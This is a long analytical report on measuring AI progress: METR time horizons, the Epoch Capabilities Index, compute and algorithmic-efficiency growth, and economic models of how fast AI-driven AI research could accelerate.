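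Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the time horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

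The evidence since 2023 supports a doubling time of about four months more strongly than one of seven months. The 89-day figure depends on the shortest window and is the most vulnerable to the easy stretch that Fithian found.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's suite covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. No one benchmark can cover the whole period, because a test that is hard enough for today's models would have given every model of 2023 a score near zero. Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a curve much like METR's:

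$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared on one scale if each shares some benchmarks with a third model. As with Elo, each extra point adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of success, so linear growth in ECI points means exponential growth in those odds.

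Epoch scored GPT-4 at about 126, OpenAI's o1 at 142, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster growth roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

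The ECI and METR's time horizon show similar histories of AI progress. Epoch's rule of thumb, which the futurist Ramez Naam cites in an essay for the blog Noahpinion, is that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At the slower rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, it would double every seven and a half months. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch must have derived the rule from models that have both kinds of score.

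In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the most recent ECI record, a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The report says this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. It is also 24 points above GPT-5's score from about fifteen months earlier, a rise of 19 points a year. Some of the increase may come from the new statistical method described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), and scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. On Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimates that the company's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), though how much of that speedup AI itself caused is a separate question.

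The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models specifically for those subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

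Progress over the same period looks very different when measured by log-perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to compare models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. Over those years, METR's horizon rose a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to 5.9 hours. Perplexity covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages. Perplexity improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured perplexity.

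### Extending the trend to a year and a career

The figures below show when AI could do tasks that take a person a year, or a 40-year career, if METR's trend continued. They are not a forecast that it will. They start at 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range before the November update, and count a work-year as 2,000 hours and a career as 80,000.

Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or about 7 doublings. Going from a year to a career is a further 40-fold increase, or about 5.3 doublings.

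| Doubling time | 16 hours to a work-year | Work-year to a career | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 16 months | 36 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 21 months | 49 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 37 months | 86 months |

The largest error ErnestScribbler considered was that the true horizon could be 2.3 times longer or shorter than 16 hours. That would change the total number of doublings by only 1.2, or about five months at a doubling time of four months. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds more than three years to the total time.

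### Why a long time horizon is not Einstein level

METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of computer work with clear instructions, and software can score the results. The last column therefore doesn't show the time until AI can do a great scientist's life's work. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

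The November update tested some of the missing abilities. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging what is worth doing or whether an argument is good, which is closer to Einstein's work than fixing software is.

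AI also does worse on real research work than METR's figures suggest. Naam estimates from OpenAI's internal data that the company's models could do research tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability in the first seven months of 2026. METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, twelve times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two figures come from different models and different tasks, so the messiness of real work explains only part of the gap.

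It is harder to say whether real-world ability is also growing more slowly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete about 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months. The length of real research task that AI can sometimes complete may therefore be growing quickly, and much faster than the length it can complete reliably.

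Even a perfect measurement of very long tasks would not place Einstein on METR's scale. His eight years of work on gravity come to some 16,000 hours, only three doublings beyond a work-year, but most physicists would not have found general relativity even in eighty years. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people who succeed, so length is a poor measure of a task that almost nobody could do in any amount of time. A career also isn't one long task in METR's sense, because much of it consists of separate problems, and METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

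Finally, a horizon could become infinite without the AI becoming infinitely intelligent. Ord compares METR's measure to *mean time between failures*, the engineering term for how long a machine runs, on average, before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI works in one-hour steps and gets 99 percent of them right. It runs for about 100 hours between mistakes. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 percent, it runs for about 1,000 hours, and if its accuracy reaches 100 percent, the time between mistakes is infinite.

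Ord compares an infinite time horizon to an infinity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Schwarzschild's equations contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates and that other coordinates removed it. An infinite time horizon would similarly come from the choice of measure, because it disappears when researchers measure the percentage of tasks the AI gets right. Not every change of scale removes an infinity. Switching to logarithms doesn't, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

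An AI with an infinite METR horizon would do tasks of any length without error, provided they were the kinds of tasks in METR's suite. Ord points out that it might still be uncreative, need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning from its own work. Another AI could be much better at the same kind of work, by solving harder problems or using far less compute.

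## Growth in computing power and in algorithmic efficiency

Time horizons and ECI scores show how fast AI has improved, but not why. Most forecasts of a takeoff start from two growth rates, one for compute and one for algorithmic efficiency. Researchers know fairly well how fast compute grew, at least up to 2024, but their estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

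### Training runs and the stock of chips

The compute used to train notable models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take that figure from Epoch AI and warn that data on training compute since 2024 is scarce. The rate is therefore well supported for earlier years but less certain for 2026.

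The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows more slowly. It multiplies by about 3.3 each year, doubling every seven months, according to a 2026 estimate by Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

These two growth rates can't both continue indefinitely. If the largest training runs grow 4.5 times a year and the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3 times, the share of the world's chip time that a single run needs rises by 36 percent a year. After five years that share is nearly five times as large. A developer can make its biggest run grow faster than its supply of chips for a while by taking compute away from experiments. In 2024 only about 10 percent of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public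 model. Starting from that split, a developer with a gap of 36 percent a year would have no compute left to move after about seven years, and the loss of experiments would probably harm its research well before then.

### More spending and better chips

Computing capacity grows because companies spend more and each dollar buys more computing every year. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a lower figure of about 1.3. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year, spending must grow about 2.2 times a year using the higher figure, or 2.5 times using the lower one.

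Since the two factors multiply, their contributions should be compared by their logarithms. By that measure, better chips account for between a fifth and a third of the growth in capacity, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Chip design improves largely independently of any one company's budget, but the size of the economy limits how long spending can more than double every year. An industry that spent 1 percent of world output on AI computing, and multiplied that spending by 2.5 each year, would need nearly all of world output after five years.

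### What could slow compute growth by 2030

Cunningham and colleagues expect that capital might limit compute growth, as might electric power and the growth of the wider economy. AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, fast enough to keep up with their spending. But the companies finance most of that spending from outside investment, so compute growth depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

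Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth will slow because of longer lead times between committing to new capacity and being able to use it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite this argument and add a projection based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, which assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

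Local opposition has also recently become a limit. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These cancellations are still small compared with what the industry builds. Chip supply could become a limit at any time, since a shortage at a few manufacturers would hold back every developer at once.

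None of these limits has a firm date. The evidence for a slowdown in compute growth around the end of the decade is stronger than the evidence for a stop. A takeoff that began before 2028 might be over before the slowdown.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The basic way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a score and compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach it. By 2019, researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 1/44 of the compute, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

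Algorithmic progress is harder to measure in language models, because few developers train a new model just to match an old score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected 230 published models, 103 of them transformers (the design that nearly all current language models use) and 127 of older types. They fitted a statistical model that uses each language model's size, training data and date to estimate how well it predicts text. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of close to 3 times a year and about 22,000 times in total.

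In this method, algorithmic efficiency is whatever compute doesn't explain. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, economists estimate technology's contribution to economic growth in the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Such a residual also includes the effects of anything the researcher left out and any error in the estimated contribution of compute. In a separate 2025 note, Whitfill argued that the better-funded models may also have used better algorithms, and that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain by a factor of about ten. A tenfold cut would lower the gain over eleven years from 22,000 times to 2,200 times, or about 2 times a year.

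Whitfill and colleagues estimate efficiency from METR's time horizon, so their figure includes later stages of training as well as pretraining. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Within one family of models, the algorithms stay the same and only the amount of compute differs. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.
2. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew about 3.6 times a year. On the relationship in step 1, compute alone could have produced that growth only by increasing about 17 times a year.
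3. Training compute actually grew about 4.5 times a year.
4. Better algorithms must have supplied the missing factor, which is about 3.7.

These figures are rounded. The paper's own calculation gives 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 37. The interval is wide partly because step 1 depends on just two families of models.

The ECI can be used in a similar way to estimate algorithmic progress. According to Tadepalli, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, attributes 0.30 units of yearly capability growth to software and 0.27 to compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, this split implies that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 5 to 6.

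Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he also warns that relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates can change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives the highest estimate. It puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level that someone has already reached at 16- to 60-fold.

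| Estimate | Gain per year | What it holds fixed | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | about 1.5 | text prediction | retrained small models, plus published estimates, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.1 to 2.5 | text prediction | the same experiments, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 (1.8 to 6.3) | text prediction | 230 published language models, 2012–2023 |
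| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 (2 to 37) | METR time horizon | models with known training compute, 2019–2025 |
| *Rosetta Stone* split | about 5 to 6 | ECI | many benchmarks combined |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 | the whole process of building a model | not specific to pretraining |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | a level already reached | later models that catch up |

The range looks like plain disagreement, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

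### Catching up is easier than leading

Suppose a company trains the best model in the world with 1,000 units of compute, and a year later a rival matches it with 30. On a catch-up measure, efficiency has improved 33-fold. But the rival knew the goal was reachable, could read about some of the methods, and could train on text written by the leading model. These advantages don't help the leading company surpass its own best model, so its next model won't get 33 times more out of each unit of compute.

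MIRI's estimate is useful for judging how quickly a capability spreads once it exists. It is a poor guide to how quickly AI will pass from human level to far beyond it, because no one will have a superintelligence to copy from. Estimating the speed of a takeoff requires the gain at the frontier, which most of the evidence suggests is between 2-fold and 10-fold a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

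Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, removed one modern feature at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older type of network to the transformer, improved it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

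Their explanation is that a few inventions help more as models get larger. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, across a range of sizes. For each type, the error that more training can still remove falls as a power of compute:

$$L - L_0 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the model's error at predicting text, $L_0$ is the error that no amount of training removes, *C* is compute, and *a* is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. If an LSTM trained with compute *C* performs as well as a transformer trained with *C/f*, then *f* is the transformer's advantage. Setting the two errors equal gives

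$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM. When this trend is extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Correcting the balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7, and this also helps more at large scale. Including the other improvements, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier.

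The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). The largest models of 2023 were thousands of times bigger. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than the experiments suggest, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The upper figure would account for all of the original 22,000. LSTMs might also scale better than they did here if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

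Independent evidence indicates that algorithmic efficiency for small models has grown by more than 1.5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 by 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, for a model that is tiny by current standards. However, many people compete to train GPT-2-sized models quickly, so that scale may have received disproportionate attention.

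When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and use more compute for each model than for the last. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero. The 63 percent growth comes entirely from the extra compute, because nobody invents anything during the series.

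### Training costs and running costs

Three well-known estimates put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at 3 to 4 times a year: one from Ho and colleagues in 2024, a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in 2025, and 3 from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper on the prices companies charge for using AI. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because Ho and Amodei were estimating the cost of training a model, while *The Price of Progress* deals with the cost of running one.

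The cost of running a model can fall without training becoming more efficient. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model costs less to run, but someone must first pay to train the large one. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than usual. According to estimates that Tadepalli cites, using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts running costs roughly tenfold.

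The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those figures include the effects of cheaper chips and competition between companies. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove both effects by looking at models that anyone can download and run, and by dividing out the improvement in hardware. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it found that the remaining fall in price was a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

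More efficient training helps produce a more capable AI. If an AI needs less computing power to run, a company can run more copies of it. Some models of a software intelligence explosion require many automated researchers running on a fixed supply of chips.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 of 2025. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice questions, which its developers made to raise its benchmark scores. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover that material. Qwen3 scores higher for its compute largely because its training data prepared it for the benchmarks. Researchers who account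 only for compute will attribute the difference to algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by improving the model and the data separately. They replaced GPT-2's design with OLMo-2's, which includes most of the improvements of the intervening years. They replaced OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended, with much larger modern collections that classifiers filter for quality. Better data contributed more than better models, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant.

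Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, and a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one. That gain is substantial but far below 22,000. However, these comparisons cover only pretraining, and the data in Beren's example was aimed at benchmarks, where it could have a much larger effect.

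Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web pages gives a one-time boost, because a developer can throw out the bad pages only once. They are more hopeful about further gains from data for the later stages of training, such as problems whose answers a computer can check. AI systems may be able to help produce that kind of data.

### The choice of ability measure

The same method gives very different answers on different measures of ability. Since 2023, METR's time horizons have grown by a factor of about 6.9 a year. If ten times the compute still makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, effective compute must have grown by a factor of about 70 a year. Training compute accounts for a factor of 4.5 a year, which leaves a factor of about 16 for better algorithms.

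The ECI gives a much lower figure for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues find that models with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher on the ECI. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Computing power accounts for a factor of 4.5, which leaves a factor of only about 2.2 a year for algorithmic efficiency.

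Neither number is very reliable. The relationship between horizon and compute comes from models that didn't yet have the long reasoning training of later ones, and that training may have lengthened horizons far more than it raised other abilities. The ECI comparison probably errs in the opposite direction, by overstating the effect of compute. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms, so some of the 15 points come from the algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A jump of that size greatly raises the yearly average over a short period but has very little effect on it over a decade.

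Most of the evidence for the frontier that includes the later stages of training points to growth of 3 to 10 times a year, though both of these rough calculations fall outside that range. The lower rates from Gundlach and colleagues cover only pretraining up to 2023 and leave out reasoning models.

### How much of the progress came from software

With growth rates for both inputs, a researcher can divide the credit for AI's progress between them. Tadepalli does this with the figures from Whitfill and colleagues. As with spending and chips, the shares are shares of the logarithm:

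$$\text{software share} = \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 3.5 + \ln 4.5} \approx 0.46$$

Algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, and compute for 54 percent. Given the uncertainty in the algorithmic rate, the algorithmic share ranges from 31 to 71 percent. It is 40 percent using the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues, and 52 percent using the *Rosetta Stone* split, so every central estimate divides the credit roughly in half. The shares agree more closely than the growth rates do because they depend on the logarithm of the algorithmic rate, which changes only modestly even when the error in the rate is large.

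The calculation divides the credit for growth that happened while both compute and algorithmic efficiency were rising. It doesn't show whether one would have risen without the other, so it doesn't imply that progress would continue at 46 percent of its old speed if compute stopped growing.

### If compute stops growing

Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need compute, and that each discovery makes the next one harder. In their model, algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate only while the compute for experiments grows at a steady rate. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress and the growth of the time horizon also halve. If compute stays constant, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

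With OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth after 2028, the model puts AI that can do month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80 percent of the time seven years later than the simple trend. The delays are longest for the most demanding levels, because AI reaches those after compute growth has slowed.

The model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone because it gives research labour no role in finding algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. When they add human researchers to the calculation, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. They don't include AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the number of human staff. The forecast is best read as a forecast of what happens if compute remains the bottleneck.

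Scale-dependent gains give a second reason to expect a slowdown. If the transformer's advantage grows only because developers keep training larger models, it stops growing when the models stop getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$\text{ability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. A million automated researchers could keep improving *A* beyond 100 without making the AI any more able. Scale-dependence also makes good ideas harder to spot, since an invention that would greatly improve a huge model may look useless in a small experiment.

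The counter-argument is that developers found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. A company that expects ten times more compute every year or two has little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget, and might not recognise their value if it found them. If compute were fixed, researchers would look for such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent because they can't afford large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement on fixed compute may still be possible if research changes direction.

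No one has tested which side is right, because compute kept growing throughout the period in question. But the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues weakens the common assumption that algorithmic efficiency would keep improving at its historical rate on a fixed supply of chips.

### The time to a thousandfold gain

A worked example shows how much the dispute over algorithms matters. It takes 4.5 times a year as the growth rate of training compute and combines it with a low, a middle and a high rate for algorithms. At the low rate, effective compute grows 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 times a year, and a thousandfold gain takes

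$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 6.75} \approx 3.6 \text{ years}$$

The last column repeats the calculation with compute held constant.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time if compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.75-fold | 43 months | 17 years |
| 3 | 13.5-fold | 32 months | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 45-fold | 22 months | 3 years |

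The dispute changes the estimated times by a factor of two if compute keeps growing, and by almost a factor of six if it doesn't. The last column also assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, so the true times could be longer if the gains depend on scale, or shorter if AI speeds up the research. Whether software research yields enough progress to keep accelerating is a separate question.

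A thousandfold gain in effective compute also produces much less than a thousandfold gain in ability. On the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues measured, it would make an AI's time horizon about 23 times as long, extending it from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about nine working weeks. It would add about 45 points to the AI's ECI score, slightly more than the 41-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which took developers three and a half years.

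## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

Algorithmic efficiency can grow at a fairly steady rate for years while people do the research. Once AI does the research, that rate depends on how good the AI has already become, so a forecast needs an equation that includes this feedback. Most recent models take their equation from the economics of innovation.

### Jones's law of idea production

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast research produces new ideas. Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both apply it to AI:

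$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing the equation by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

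$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate the same staff can achieve falls by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes them twice as long as the one before.

A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth if β is above zero. Jones attributed long-run growth to a rising number of researchers. In his equation, if that number grows by 1 percent a year, technology eventually grows by λ/β percent a year.

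The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to software research*, or *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, it makes it about 1.4 times as efficient.

### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI can do research as well as a person and does all of it. The amount of labour is then the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. With compute *C* and software efficiency *A*,

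$$L = C \times A$$

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and a growth rate of $\delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of *A* now has two effects. The extra labour raises the growth rate by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1. It stays exponential if *r* is exactly 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

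Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Like the ratio λ/β, this exponent exceeds 1 only when λ exceeds β, but the two values usually differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises research output by 0.8 percent, the loop through AI has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If existing ideas also help researchers find new ones, with a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9. This is below the threshold of 1, so progress slows even though AI is improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

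More chips speed up progress without moving the threshold. If λ is 1, doubling *C* once halves the time each doubling of software efficiency takes. Continued growth in compute has a larger effect. If *r* is 0.8 and the supply of chips keeps doubling, software efficiency eventually doubles four times for every doubling of compute. An *r* below 1 therefore implies a slowdown only when compute is fixed or nearly fixed.

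The threshold also applies only if AI does all the research. Suppose instead that a fixed human staff works alongside the AI researchers, that humans and AI can do all the same tasks, and that AI supplies a share *s* of the total labour. A 1 percent gain in *A* then adds only *s* percent to the labour, so progress accelerates only if *s* × λ exceeds β, which means *s* must exceed 1/*r*. At an *r* of 1.2, AI must supply 83 percent of the labour before progress accelerates. Bostrom's crossover, where AI contributes more than people do, comes at about 50 percent. With chips and human staff fixed, AI could therefore do most of the research for some time while progress was still slowing down.

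### Ten doublings at different values of *r*

To show how much *r* matters, we set λ to 1 and assume the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. Each later doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by roughly a thousand.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings | Formula reaches infinity after |
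|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 139 months | never |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 11.8 months | 17 months | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 10 months | never |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.7 months | 6.2 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 2 months | 9.2 months |

The time to the first thousandfold gain hardly depends on which side of the threshold *r* falls. It is about three months longer at 0.95 than at 1.05, even though growth keeps slowing at 0.95 and heads for infinity at 1.05. For a takeoff that needs only a thousandfold gain, the length of the first doubling matters far more, because every time in the table is a multiple of it. If the first doubling took six months, the first thousandfold gain would take about three years at an *r* of 1.2. The value of *r* matters much more for the next thousandfold gain, which in the table takes two months at 1.2 and more than eleven years at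 0.8.

Even when *r* is 0.8, growth never stops. Efficiency is proportional to the fourth power of the elapsed time, so it becomes 16 times as high whenever that time doubles.

Two research systems with the same *r* can also accelerate at different speeds. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and β is also halved, *r* is still 1.2, but the first ten doublings take 7.8 months and the formula reaches infinity after almost 18 months, about twice as long as before. Ord warns that this kind of model is extremely sensitive near its thresholds, while measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy. At an *r* of 1.05, each doubling is only 3 percent shorter than the last, and nobody could detect that in a few years of benchmark scores.

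### What an infinity in the formula signals

At an *r* of 1.2, every doubling takes about 89 percent as long as the previous one. Adding up infinitely many such intervals gives a finite total:

$$1 + 0.891 + 0.891^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.891} \approx 9.2 \text{ months}$$

The hundredth doubling takes 28 seconds and leaves the software about $10^{30}$ times as efficient as it was at the start. Nobody could design, train and test a better AI in 28 seconds, so the equation must stop describing real research well before month 9.2.

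Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes the infinity would really occur. He argues that a formula can be useful over a limited range, as exponential growth is for a population that later runs out of room. In this example the formula covers a millionfold gain in 8.3 months, so it could hold for nearly everything of interest and fail only in the final weeks. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that in finite natural systems, growth of this kind usually slows far short of infinity and turns into an S-shaped curve.

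Human population growth is a possible example. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied population over the past million years and found that its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. If that pattern continued, the population would also become infinite at a finite date. But growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the curve stopped fitting while the population was still in the billions.

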